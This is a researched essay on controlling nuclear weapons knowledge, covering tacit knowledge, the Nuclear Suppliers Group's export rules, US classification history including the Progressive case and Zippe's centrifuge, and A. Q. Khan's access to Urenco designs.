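One American case avoids the problem of fissile material. The Livermore laboratory, founded in 1952, could draw on the national stock and on Los Alamos's written records, but relations between the two laboratories were poor and few of its staff had designed a weapon. Its first two tests, in 1953, failed, one so badly that the tower holding the bomb was still standing. Its first success came in March 1955. But Livermore had deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and was trying an unusual material, so ambition may explain the failures just as well as inexperience does. Foreign programmes, which were more cautious, all seem to have succeeded with their first test. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this counts against a strong version of their view.

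Hydrogen bombs fit the theory less well. Four countries followed the United States from an atomic to a hydrogen bomb, and three of them did it faster than the Americans had. MacKenzie and Spinardi infer that tacit knowledge matters most for a country's first bomb.

The details of the copying are better evidence than the dates. Although the British had taken part in the original work, they still could not make some of the components without long experimentation. Khariton's remark is harder to interpret, because a careful team, whatever its skill, would probably have checked a stolen design.

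Iraq's programme dates from a later period, when a buyer could get much of the equipment ready-made. From the mid-1970s Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs, many of them from Western companies. By 1991 it had produced at least five designs but had not settled on a final one. An American weapon designer considered them all primitive. A shortage of skilled people held back both enrichment and design. But Israel had also bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, which forced Iraq to concentrate on the harder task of enriching uranium.

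Dennis draws a moderate conclusion from much the same cases. He thinks that a lack of tacit knowledge, which he calls a "show slower", is unlikely to stop a programme but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. He worked from the published history, without access to secret material, and relied heavily on MacKenzie and Spinardi, so his article adds little independent support. But his conclusion needs less evidence to support it than uninvention does, and it fits the available evidence better.

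An institution may also be able to preserve its members' skills after they leave, or rebuild them. *TRUTH is Generated HERE* (2006), by an anthropologist who spent six years at Los Alamos, considers what happened after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Weapon scientists there worried about lost skills. Yet nearly fifteen years later, with many of the most experienced designers gone, she found the American weapons programmes "remarkably healthy". The government was paying several billion dollars a year for new computers and experiments, and the laboratories expected to certify a new warhead without a test. She thought MacKenzie and Spinardi had paid too little attention to how newcomers learn the work by joining a community with a shared purpose. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) describes its current efforts to preserve weapons knowledge and teach it to new staff.

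This is a good reason to doubt that a test ban alone would make a nuclear power lose its weapons expertise. It does not show what would happen after two generations without any weapons work, because the American laboratories never stopped. Part of her evidence is that nobody had openly challenged the credibility of the arsenal. This measures confidence in the arsenal, and without tests outsiders cannot easily tell whether that confidence is justified.

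### What follows for control

A stolen document is less useful than it seems, but it can still help. Fuchs's papers, together with what the Americans had published, gave the Soviet team the confidence to pursue fewer approaches at once. How much a document helps depends on who receives it. The Soviet Union had excellent physicists. A. Q. Khan apparently promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis doubts that anyone there could have used it and thinks Libya would have depended on its supplier for every skill it lacked.

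A government should worry more about a foreign programme's access to experienced people than about its collection of papers. In the 1930s, Ernest Lawrence's group at Berkeley published many papers about cyclotrons, an early type of particle accelerator, but other laboratories often could not build the machines until they hired one of his students.

Still, one expert rarely brings everything a programme needs. More than twenty British scientists returned from Los Alamos, but their combined knowledge had large gaps, some of the most serious in metals and manufacture. A government that watches only well-known physicists may miss the machinist or metallurgist whom a foreign programme needs more. Useful expertise can also come from outside nuclear weapons work. Khariton had studied conventional explosives during the war, and South Africa's engineers became more competent through foreign cooperation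 on nuclear power.

These controls mostly gain time. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows a programme and gives others a better chance of detecting it. Dennis would use the delay for diplomacy and economic pressure. The delay may be short for some technologies, and Kemp's view that most states could build a basic centrifuge unaided suggests that the centrifuge is one. The delay can also shrink as manufacturers build skill into equipment. Dennis's example is PCR, a method of copying DNA. At first each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands" to make it work, and now it can buy a machine. Once a machine can replace a skill that a weapons programme needs, controlling the people who have that skill achieves much less, and a government has to control the machine.

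## Defining the technology to be controlled: the Nuclear Suppliers Group's text

A law that controls knowledge must describe it precisely enough that an engineer can tell when to apply for a licence and a court can punish someone who fails to apply. Most supplier governments take their description from the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Part 1 of the group's guidelines covers the Trigger List, which includes reactors and gas centrifuges, and Part 2 covers the dual-use list, which includes machine tools, valves and lasers. Both parts define "technology" in nearly the same words but attach different conditions to it.

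The July 2023 versions of the two parts are the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) and its *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023). On 21 April 2026 the IAEA published consolidated editions that include the changes agreed in 2023, 2024 and 2025. The only 2025 change that the Group described in a May 2026 presentation concerned turboexpanders, which cool a gas by expanding it through a turbine.

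### What counts as technology

Both parts define technology as "specific information required" for the development, production or use of a listed item. General knowledge of nuclear physics is therefore not covered, however useful it might be to a weapons programme.

"Development" means everything before production, from design research to the testing of prototypes. "Production" covers activities from construction and manufacture to quality assurance. The guidelines introduce both lists with "such as", so an activity they do not mention can still count. "Use" has a closed list: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Part 1 has "or" before the last of these and Part 2 has "and". Read literally, Part 2 would control instructions only if they covered all six activities. The group can hardly have meant this, because another clause in Part 2 gives special permission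 for information on only four of them, which would be unnecessary if that information were already uncontrolled.

The information can take the form of technical data or technical assistance. Technical assistance includes "skills" and "working knowledge", so the definition covers unwritten knowledge, although "specific information" describes tacit knowledge poorly. A licensing officer can compare a drawing with the list, but a technician's feel for balancing a rotor is much harder to assess, and the technician may be unable to describe it on an application form. The officer would have to judge by the job the technician is going to do.

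"Required" is the vaguest word in the definition, and neither part explains it. It could mean only information the recipient could not do without, or more broadly any information that helps. Advice to wear gloves would have helped Iran's centrifuge technicians, but they did not require it in the narrow sense, because they eventually worked it out for themselves.

Britain controls nuclear technology more broadly than technology for other goods, because the term "required" does not apply to it, according to the UK government's *Export of technology*. Even the minimum information needed for a patent application is controlled. A British company may therefore need a licence to send something that a competitor in a country with a narrower reading can send freely.

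Some knowledge applies equally to listed and unlisted items. Companies separate isotopes of elements other than uranium for medicine and research, and some of their plants closely resemble uranium enrichment plants. A general note in Part 1 advises governments to review their laws for this work and consult one another, and acknowledges that in particular cases the right protection will be essentially the same as for uranium.

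### The national-law clause and the exemptions

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, technology directly associated with a listed item should receive the same scrutiny and control as the item itself. If a centrifuge needs a licence, so do its drawings and a course on how to build it. But both parts of the guidelines add the words "to the extent permitted by national legislation", so a government whose law covers e-mailed drawings but not conversation can follow them without licensing the latter.

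The guidelines also expect governments to have licensing rules, enforcement and penalties, so the clause does not excuse inaction. But the group sets no minimum for what national law must cover when someone passes on technology by speaking. The guidelines also do not define "transfer", so each government has to decide whether teaching a foreign engineer inside its own borders counts as one.

Both parts exempt information in the public domain, meaning technology that someone has made available without restrictions, other than copyright, on its further spread. The Trigger List outlines the chemistry of Purex, the usual method of reprocessing spent fuel, so in practice the control applies to the details of plants and equipment rather than to the general process. The definition does not address leaks, such as a stolen drawing posted online. A government could argue that the drawing's owner never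 lifted the restrictions, and an exporter could argue that anyone can now read it.

The other exemption is for basic scientific research, which the guidelines define as work done "principally to acquire new knowledge of the fundamental principles" of phenomena and not primarily directed towards a practical aim. This exemption depends on the purpose of the work, so a physicist studying how thin cylinders vibrate could claim it for measurements that would not be exempt if an engineer recorded them to improve a centrifuge rotor.

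### How the Trigger List and the dual-use list differ

The conditions for supplying technology depend on which list contains the item. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), which reproduces the group's description of itself, calls the Trigger List illustrative and the dual-use list definitive. Trigger List entries cover items "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. Dual-use entries are narrower and more technical, so an exporter can more easily tell whether they cover a machine and therefore the technology for it.

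| | Part 1: Trigger List | Part 2: dual-use list |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | A recipient state without nuclear weapons must have IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material | The supplier must judge whether there is an unacceptable risk of diversion |
| Promise about use | The recipient's government rules out any nuclear explosive | The end user states the use and place, and the supplier obtains an assurance against explosive or unsafeguarded nuclear use |
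| Technology that comes with a licensed item | No general permission | The minimum for installation, operation, maintenance and repair, for the same end user |
| Copies | Exports made with the help of supplied technology need the same assurances from the next recipient | The assurance extends to any replica |

The last row shows how the group tries to control knowledge after a supplier has handed it over. If a country learns from a foreign supplier how to make reactor parts and then exports its own, under Part 1 it should obtain the same assurances from its customer that it gave its supplier. For enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, it also needs the original supplier's consent. This applies even to equipment that only uses a similar physical or chemical process, if the equipment derives from what the supplier provided. This is easier to enforce for a complete plant than for a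 method that an engineer has learned and partly changed.

Part 1 also has exceptions to its safeguards condition, and members have disputed how others used them. One allows supplies essential to the safety of existing plants, and another covers contracts signed before the group adopted the condition in 1992. Between the late 1990s and 2007, Russia relied on both to send nuclear fuel and equipment to India. In 2004, China used the exception for old contracts to supply reactors to Pakistan. Other members objected that the earlier agreements contained no real commitment to supply anything. The Nuclear Suppliers Group has no procedure for checking whether its members apply the guidelines correctly, so nobody could impose a ruling. Members that disagree about whether a document is a contract to supply reactors will probably disagree more often about whether a week of teaching conveys "specific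 information".

### Enrichment technology and black-box supply

The strictest rules concern enrichment and reprocessing. They date largely from 2011, when the members amended paragraphs 6 and 7 of Part 1 (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2012).

Under paragraph 6, suppliers should not authorise a transfer of enrichment or reprocessing plants, equipment or technology unless the recipient meets at least six criteria. It must:

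- belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and comply fully with it;
- not be under IAEA scrutiny for a serious breach of its safeguards agreement;
- follow the group's guidelines and have reported to the UN Security Council that its export controls are effective;
- have an agreement with the supplier's government that rules out explosive use, guarantees permanent safeguards and covers retransfer;
- accept agreed standards of physical protection;
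- commit itself to IAEA safety standards.

It also needs an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and access. Until it has one, a regional inspection arrangement that the IAEA has approved is enough.

In 2008 the group exempted India, which never joined the treaty, from the general safeguards condition, so members can supply its civilian reactors and the technology for them. But the exemption applies only to transfers that meet all the group's other rules, as revised, so the treaty membership criterion adopted in 2011 excludes India from enrichment and reprocessing technology.

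Paragraph 7 covers only enrichment, and is meant to let a customer run an enrichment plant without learning how to build another. For any enrichment method that had worked on a significant scale by the end of 2008, including the gas centrifuge, suppliers should avoid transferring "enabling design and manufacturing technology" as far as practicable. They should also seek the customer's agreement to conditions that prevent it from copying the plant. They may share what regulators need, and what the customer needs to install and operate the plant safely, without revealing the enabling technology. Specialists call this black-box supply, though the paragraph does not use the term.

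Suppliers should also seek a legally binding promise that the customer will not enrich uranium beyond 20 per cent in the plant or in any other plant based on the same technology, including any the customer builds by copying the design.

The black-box rule has exceptions for joint ventures. Partners from different countries may develop a new enrichment method together and share what they learn, but the black-box conditions apply to transfers of the resulting plants and equipment no later than when the partners deploy a prototype. Partners in an existing joint enterprise may also continue to exchange enabling technology with one another. A multinational centrifuge company can therefore apply black-box terms to its customers while its designs circulate among several countries, so a lapse by any one partner could expose them.

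Black-box supply addresses the right problem, because a centrifuge customer that cannot make rotors depends on its supplier. But the rule has many qualifications, such as "seek" and "as far as practicable", and a customer with the machines on its own territory might open one. Its operators will also gain experience of running a cascade, which would be useful in a secret plant. And if Kemp is right about basic centrifuges, black-box supply mainly protects more advanced designs.

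The rule also conflicts with the treaty's promise of scientific exchange. Developing countries in the Non-Aligned Movement claim a right to training and research "without discrimination", as Maletta and colleagues report. Paragraph 7 is meant to accommodate them. It makes every state that meets the criteria eligible for enrichment technology and bars suppliers from using the special arrangements to cancel that right. But a state that qualifies to buy a plant will probably not get the knowledge it would need to build its own.

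### Whether the catch-all reaches knowledge

The 2004 catch-all provision, paragraph 5 of Part 2, applies to unlisted items that "are or may be intended" for a nuclear explosive activity. Such activity includes researching, manufacturing or testing a bomb or its components.

The catch-all paragraph refers only to "items". Elsewhere, Part 2 repeatedly lists "equipment, materials, software, or related technology" and distinguishes technology from the item it concerns, which suggests that the catch-all covers goods alone. But the dual-use list has numbered entries for technology, so a government can reasonably treat technology as an item too. The European Union's 2021 export-control regulation does so, defining dual-use items to include software and technology. The group leaves implementation to domestic licensing practice, so whether an unlisted drawing needs permission depends on the country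 it comes from.

The catch-all in paragraph 5 is also narrower than the rule for listed items because it covers only explosive activity. Suppliers should refuse listed technology for an unsafeguarded enrichment plant even without evidence of a bomb. But the catch-all applies to an expert who gives unlisted advice to a secret enrichment plant only if the government can connect the plant to a weapon. Part 2 lets governments go further by applying the guidelines to other items they consider significant.

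### Five transfers classified

Suppose a company in a member state sells a flow-forming machine, which shapes metal into thin-walled tubes, to a firm in a country that meets the safeguards condition. The machine is on the dual-use list. The seller also makes rotors for gas centrifuges, which are on the Trigger List. The seller might pass five pieces of knowledge to the customer along with the machine.

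A published article on how spinning tubes vibrate is in the public domain, so the seller can send it without a licence. An unpublished draft is not yet freely available, so its author would have to rely on the exemption for basic research, which does not cover work mainly meant to improve a rotor.

The machine's manual is technical data for "use". The licence for the machine also covers the manual, provided that it goes to the same customer and contains only the minimum needed for installation, operation, maintenance and repair. Overhaul and refurbishing also count as "use", but this permission does not include them, so a chapter on rebuilding the machine would need separate approval. Drawings from which the customer could build a second machine would need it too. The licence for a centrifuge would not automatically cover its manual, because Part 1 contains no such permission.

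A week of training on the machine is technical assistance, and how it is controlled depends on what the instructor teaches, which the course title and invoice might not show. The machine's licence can cover lessons in operating it, just as it can cover the manual. But if the instructor spends a day explaining how to form centrifuge rotors on it, that day concerns the production of a Trigger List item, and the seller should get permission under Part 1. The government should normally refuse under paragraph 7, because this is enabling manufacturing technology.

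The guidelines list consulting services as technical assistance and make no exception for advice given by telephone. If a consultant explains how to correct an unbalanced rotor, the advice is probably technology for a Trigger List item. National law may be narrower. The UK government treats a telephone or video call as a transfer where a document contains the technology, as when someone reads out an instruction sheet. The Council of the European Union described a similar limit in 2005 under the regulation then in force. A consultant who speaks from memory might fall outside such a rule, though separate rules on technical assistance could still apply. In the United States, the call could come under Part 810.

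Unpublished test results for a rotor on the Trigger List are technical data for a listed item, whether they come from testing a prototype, which is part of development, or from routine tests of finished rotors, which are part of production. The exemptions for public-domain information and basic scientific research do not apply, because the results are unpublished and serve a practical aim. If the results reveal how to design or make a better rotor, the government should treat them as enabling technology and withhold them. Results for an unlisted rotor, such as one in an energy-storage flywheel, would not be controlled unless they were specific to a listed item or the catch-all applied.

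The article and the test data are the easiest to classify because an official can read them. The training and the telephone call are harder because their content may exist only in the instructor's plans or the consultant's memory, and the exporter usually has to make the first judgment alone.

### From common wording to national practice

Several member governments drafted the Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2025 good-practice paper on intangible transfers. The group describes it as an overview of practical measures and key considerations for limiting unlicensed transfers of the technology the group controls. The paper recommends that governments make their existing controls work for transfers that involve no goods, and it does not change the definitions in the guidelines. It came out of a review, begun in 2022, of all the group's good-practice papers.

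The members also endorsed a revised paper on companies' internal compliance, which the Nuclear Suppliers Group expressly describes as not legally binding. Guidance on intangible transfers is not binding either, because the guidelines it supports are not. A government that endorsed this guidance can still choose not to require a licence for advice given by telephone.

Members also adopt changes to the lists at different times. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines* page says that changes appear on the group's website each year and in an official IAEA publication every three years, and that governments may act on either. The members agreed the turboexpander change in July 2025, and the IAEA published it in April 2026. In the nine months between, one member could have required a licence for the newly listed machines and their technology while another did not. A change agreed in 2023 could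 have waited nearly three years for IAEA publication.

Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024(5) Implementing Appropriate Export Controls on Nuclear-Related Items and Technologies* (2024) is more positive about national practice. It rates list and catch-all controls as effective in countries including Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea. These countries belong to all four international export-control groups, so one would expect their systems to be among the best. The rating also covers controls on goods and technology together, and a country can be good at stopping exports of machines while missing most of the technology passed on in conversation.

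To limit the damage from uneven rules, a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group that refuses an export of dual-use equipment or technology notifies the others. Any member that then receives the same request should consult the one that refused before approving it. This should stop a buyer from trying one supplier after another. But members have done less of this as relations between some of them have worsened, because governments are reluctant to share sensitive information with rivals. A buyer who fails to get a training course in one member state now has a better chance of finding it in another.

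## Deciding what stays secret and what may be published

Export licensing covers only knowledge that is neither secret nor public. Published technology is exempt, so a government that lets a design appear in a journal can no longer require a licence for it. Secret nuclear information, at least in the United States, may go abroad only under an agreement between governments. A government therefore decides whether to classify information or allow its publication before it makes any licensing decision, and it cannot undo publication.

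American physicists made the first such decisions themselves. *Security Classification of Information*, by Quist, describes how they withheld several papers on nuclear fission in 1940. Probably the most important paper reported that graphite absorbs few neutrons and would therefore work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong, and spent the rest of the war trying to obtain enough heavy water to use instead. Publishing the American figures might have alerted them to their mistake.

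### Restricted Data and "born secret"

The first draft of the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 would have left basic science unrestricted and controlled only the related technology. Congress could not find a workable way to separate the two, and news of Soviet espionage made it more cautious. The final Act created a legal category, Restricted Data, for all information on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept the category and explicitly included weapon design.

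Most American secrets become secret when an official classifies them, but Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside the government. Classification officers call this "born classified", and historians often call it "born secret". Officials can only decide whether to release the information. A private inventor may lawfully work out a new way to enrich uranium but may not describe it to anyone without a clearance, and Quist notes that the inventor could even lose the right to keep the work. According to a review in Physics World, Wellerstein's history *Restricted Data* treats "born secret" as an interpretation that the 1946 Act left open.

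The government has rarely tested this power in court, because people have usually complied when it asked. In 1950 *Scientific American* cut several sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s four companies gave up private research on centrifuges. Since 1998 only the Secretary of Energy or the deputy, acting personally and in writing, has been able to determine that privately produced information is Restricted Data. The Secretary first did so in June 2001, for a method of separating isotopes with lasers.

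The 1954 Act also made it easier to release information. Previously, officials could declassify it only if publication would not harm national security. Under the Act, they only had to be satisfied that there was no "undue risk", which allowed some risk in exchange for other benefits.

### Geneva, 1955: releasing reactor science

The United States wanted those benefits for Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, so the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) began to go through its files. By February 1956 it had reviewed 25,000 technical reports, according to Krige's *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*. It released about a third completely and opened about a quarter to industrial engineers with a limited clearance.

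Much of this work was preparation for a United Nations conference in Geneva in August 1955. IAEA's *The Geneva Conference* counts 1,067 papers from 38 governments, on subjects from uranium prospecting to reactor design and nuclear chemistry. A newspaper report, *Industrial Use of Atom*, says the Americans published prices for enriched uranium and, a day later, handed out a technical encyclopaedia whose first volume described six types of reactor. The Soviet delegation surprised the meeting with detailed fission measurements that both sides had until then kept secret, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Soviet Reveals Its A-Bomb Secrets*.

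Both governments acted partly out of self-interest. Krige describes the American programme as propaganda meant to distract from a huge weapons build-up, and as a way to push reluctant companies into nuclear power. The conference was also useful for gathering intelligence, because scientists who presented their own work could judge how far their rivals had got.

The release carried a weapons risk, because making plutonium for a bomb starts with a reactor. In 1946 Congress had assumed that helping a country build reactors would help it build weapons. By 1954 it was willing to give that help and rely on safeguards to prevent misuse. Quist calls this an implicit acceptance that some recipients would use the reactors for weapons. Nobody can say how much the Geneva papers themselves contributed, because the countries that read them often received training and equipment too, as South Africa did.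 But after 1955 governments could no longer control the general science of reactors, and had to control materials, equipment and engineering details instead.

### Zippe's centrifuge

Governments took the opposite course with the centrifuge, making it secret after publishing a good deal about it. The Manhattan Project had given its centrifuge work to one laboratory, under Jesse Beams at the University of Virginia, and dropped it in 1944 because the machines kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian, and Max Steenbeck solved the problem while prisoners in the Soviet Union. *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), which draws on Kemp's research, lists three changes. The rotor spun on the tip of a needle, loose bearings let it find its own balance, and an electromagnetic field drove it as in an electric motor. None of these changes needed special materials or ideas newer than the Manhattan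 Project.

The Soviet authorities released Zippe in July 1956 after a kind of scientific quarantine in Kiev, according to Deutsches Museum's *NL 279 Zippe*. He and his former colleagues then agreed by contract to divide the right to exploit what they had learned, with Steenbeck taking the East and Zippe the West. Electricity Forum's *Slender and Elegant, It Fuels the Bomb* recounts that the Soviets had not let him take any notes, but he said the design was "in my head". At a 1957 meeting in Amsterdam, he discovered that Western researchers were far behind.

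The AEC questioned Zippe that year and in 1958 hired him to rebuild the machine at Beams's university. The work was unclassified, and his progress reports contained diagrams and photographs. The US government asked him to join its secret programme and become an American citizen. He refused and went on developing centrifuges in Germany, where he had already worked with the firm Degussa.

By then the AEC had begun to worry. In February 1960 its contractor Union Carbide reported that a small secret centrifuge plant "would not be too difficult" to build. The company then set out to make its own machines from the Soviet design. National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) reports that a team of no more than fifteen people learned to manufacture every component and had a cascade running within fifteen months. The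 team had the backing of a rich industrial company, but its speed still suggests how much a working design helps.

Classifying American gas centrifuge research would achieve little while West Germany, which had the most extensive programme, and the Netherlands left theirs open. Burr (2015), in *The Gas Centrifuge Secret*, uses declassified papers to trace how Washington persuaded both countries to classify their work. Arthur Hartman of the State Department warned that secrecy would make people suspect a German bomb programme, and that German industry might think the United States was protecting its monopoly on reactor fuel. John McCone, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wondered whether control was possible but thought it "worth trying".

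In July 1960 an American team visited Bonn, The Hague and London. The Germans were more willing than the Americans had expected, but German law did not allow them to classify information that was unclassified in Britain or the Netherlands, so the governments had to act together. The British, who had already classified their own work, pointed out that a country could probably make weapon-grade uranium using published information, though inefficiently. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch project, agreed that the Germans had published widely, even on how to link centrifuges in a cascade, but thought their unpublished practical know-how might be the key. The Americans therefore aimed to protect mainly new developments, and gave their allies a guide to what should be secret, including improved machines and the design of complete plants.

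The attempt to keep the centrifuge secret brought it publicity. Someone leaked the talks to a trade publication, and a German diplomat said that if this was classification, "our government might be better off without it". On 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* ran front-page stories, and one headline that month was "U.S. Asks Secrecy on 'Cheap' A-Bomb". West Germany still went ahead with classification, and the Dutch followed in early 1961. The arrangement was an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement".

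American officials estimated how much time secrecy might gain. In 1964 Union Carbide calculated that an advanced industrial country, such as Sweden or Japan, would need eight years to build a small secret plant on its own, but five if it had some knowledge of American developments. Countries such as India or Brazil would need about nine years on their own and seven with that knowledge. By these estimates, secrecy would delay a plant by two or three years. The figures are uncertain, though, because in 1960 the same company had estimated that an advanced country would need only five years in total.

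The four countries did not keep the secret for long, because A. Q. Khan stole Dutch-held designs in the mid-1970s. Many countries may not have needed it anyway. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports Kemp's finding that fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with very modest technical and human resources.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the United States government tried to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, the freelance writer who wrote it, had no security clearance. In February the magazine sent the text to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

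Judge Warren issued an injunction in March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, Warren (1979) accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and many skilled people, but wrote that it could give a medium-sized country "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left an elementary point out of their equation for a chain reaction, an error nobody noticed for about a year. He conceded that other countries would probably get the hydrogen bomb eventually, but thought that the time gained could matter a great deal. He also reasoned that wrongly allowing the article might lead to nuclear war, while wrongly stopping it would seriously damage press freedom but leave a later court able to correct him.

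The magazine replied that the information was already public. By June it had strong evidence. The government had mistakenly declassified two weapons reports and left them on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Warren still refused to lift the injunction. He could not tell whether any foreign agent had read the reports, and he held that a mistaken release did not put them in the public domain. He dismissed newspaper and magazine articles on the subject as speculative and too vague to compare with Morland's article.

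The injunction failed after another Madison newspaper, the *Press Connection*, printed a letter about the hydrogen bomb on 16 September by Charles Hansen, a programmer who studied the subject as an amateur. The Justice Department then dropped the case, citing the letter's publication, according to *Wrestling with Leviathan*, *The Progressive*'s own account. The magazine printed Morland's article in November. No higher court has ruled on whether the government may classify what a private citizen has worked out alone, as the "born secret" doctrine holds.

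The lawsuit may also have done some of the damage it was meant to prevent. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* asks whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. Warren's reasoning suggests that it did, at least in part. In June he relied on an earlier ruling that readers distrust an outsider's guess but believe an official in a position to know. Morland's article was an outsider's guess until the government vouched for it in court.

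### Delay and its price

The argument for secrecy is that it delays imitators and wastes their effort. An imitator who lacks the answer has to try several methods and may give up on a good one, as the Manhattan Project did with the centrifuge. That failure is also an argument for openness, because only one laboratory was working on the centrifuge and there was no second group to notice that the problems with Beams's design had simple remedies. Openness gives more people the chance to find a mistake, though it does not guarantee that anyone will, as the French equation showed.

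Secrecy can also do harm. The Manhattan Project told its workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks. Quist reports that this seriously delayed the work at least once and allegedly almost led to an accidental chain reaction at Oak Ridge. In peacetime, secrecy can also discourage research. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, told the AEC in 1960 that state secrecy would put off both researchers and investors, and that it was a "bit late" for secrecy anyway. He allowed that it might be marginally useful against the spread of weapons.

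For basic principles, secrecy is usually not worth these drawbacks. Capable outsiders can work the principles out, as Morland did and as Livermore's young physicists did for a simpler bomb, and a public attempt to suppress them confirms what is correct. Secrecy makes more sense for unpublished details of how to build and run an enrichment plant, if all the governments that have them agree to keep them secret. By 1966, no more than about 600 Americans had ever held a clearance for centrifuge technology, compared with some 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method. A government can reasonably hope to keep a secret within a group that small, but it has to start before the work is published. In 1960 it was too late to keep Zippe's basic machine secret, and the AEC itself had paid for the reports that described it.

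## Guarding designs inside a company: A.Q. Khan and the Urenco centrifuge

Classifying a design protects it only if the companies that work with it keep it secret. By the early 1970s Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had classified their centrifuge work and agreed on who could see it. Even so, Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist at a Dutch subcontractor, spent days alone with secret design documents in 1974. At the end of 1975 he left for Pakistan, where he set up a uranium enrichment programme. British and Dutch official papers record most of these events, although the Dutch criminal file on him has disappeared.

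### A secret shared by three countries

The three governments signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970 to set up a joint company, Urenco, that would enrich uranium, as Bannink recounts in *URENCO 1970‒2020*. Its Dutch plant was at Almelo. The Dutch industrial partner was Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), whose main subcontractor was FDO, an Amsterdam laboratory owned by the engineering group VMF-Stork.

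Norman Lamont, then a junior energy minister, described the security rules to the British parliament in December 1979 (Hansard, 1979). A joint committee of officials from the three governments supervised the partnership and usually met about four times a year. An annex to the treaty dealt with secrecy. The governments had agreed minimum standards, which each country applied on its own territory. People from any fourth country could see confidential information only if the joint committee expressly agreed.

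Britain and West Germany therefore depended on Dutch checks on a Dutch company's subcontractor. The committee could refuse a foreigner only if the Dutch told it about him.

### How Khan got in

Khan was born in Bhopal in 1936, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and left in 1961 to study in Europe, according to the foreword to *Project Butter Factory* (2007), a booklet by Slijper, a Dutch campaigner against the arms trade. He studied in West Berlin and Delft and earned a doctorate in metallurgy in Belgium. FDO hired him in 1972.

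Lamont confirmed that the Dutch never asked the joint committee to approve Khan. It is less clear what checks they made themselves. Tam Dalyell, the MP who had raised the matter, wondered whether FDO or the Dutch security service had vetted Khan, and Lamont did not answer. At least some of FDO's staff needed clearance for this work. Frits Veerman, a technical photographer there, had gone through a security investigation and was surprised that a foreign colleague came into contact with the same information. This detail comes from Ministerie van BZK's *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021), a memo by Dutch interior ministry lawyers who reviewed Veerman's case.

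A more thorough check in 1972 might have found nothing. Dalyell believed that Khan came to Europe as a genuine researcher and changed his purpose in the mid-1970s, and the dates fit. India exploded its first nuclear device on 18 May 1974. That September, according to a Carnegie Endowment chronology (2005), Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, to offer his services. By then he had worked at FDO for about two years. The Dutch did not apply the rule about fourth countries, although his passport was enough to trigger it, whatever his intentions.

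### Sixteen days with the German designs

Companies that handle secrets usually also follow a need-to-know rule, under which even a cleared employee sees only what the job requires. A metallurgist at FDO might have needed to know about one material or component. But late in 1974 UCN assigned Khan to translate documents on two advanced German centrifuges, the G-1 and G-2, from German into Dutch. According to the Carnegie Endowment's chronology, he had sixteen days of unsupervised access to them at Almelo. Lamont confirmed that Khan had gone there briefly as a translator. Dalyell had heard that Khan was there for ten days and that the plant had invited him for his knowledge of corrosion.

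A translator has to read the whole text, so this job gave Khan a way past the need-to-know rule even if he read nothing else. He may have read more, since according to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, he was caught reading secret documents that nobody had asked him to translate.

The Dutch may already have had reason to be wary of Khan. The Carnegie Endowment reports that Dutch intelligence began monitoring him soon after he joined FDO, because he kept asking technical questions unrelated to his own projects. If so, UCN let a man under suspicion work alone with some of its partners' most valuable designs. But in a January 2006 debate in the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, justice minister Piet Hein Donner dated the start of the case to 1975. If he was right, the first official concern came after the translation.

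### Drawings at home and a transfer to other work

In mid-1975 Khan asked Veerman to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's house. Veerman described this to the company and the security service in September 1976. If his account is correct, secret drawings had left the laboratory, and a photographer could have copied them before anyone missed the originals. FDO may have let Khan take work home, or he may have removed the drawings without permission, but either way the company was not controlling where its documents were.

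Khan lost his access to centrifuge work later that year, and accounts differ on why. According to Time, officials at Almelo caught him reading the wrong documents and asked FDO to take him back, and FDO put him in a department that had no dealings with the plant. Donner told parliament that a security official at the Ministry of Economic Affairs had Khan removed, and that a limited inquiry found no grounds for doing more. Slijper mentions several incidents, including Khan's suspicious behaviour at Nuclex, a nuclear trade fair in Basel in October 1975.

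The transfer ended Khan's access to new documents, but he kept what he had already read or copied. He also stayed on good terms with his colleagues, and the move may have warned him that he was under suspicion. In December 1975 he travelled to Pakistan and did not return to his job.

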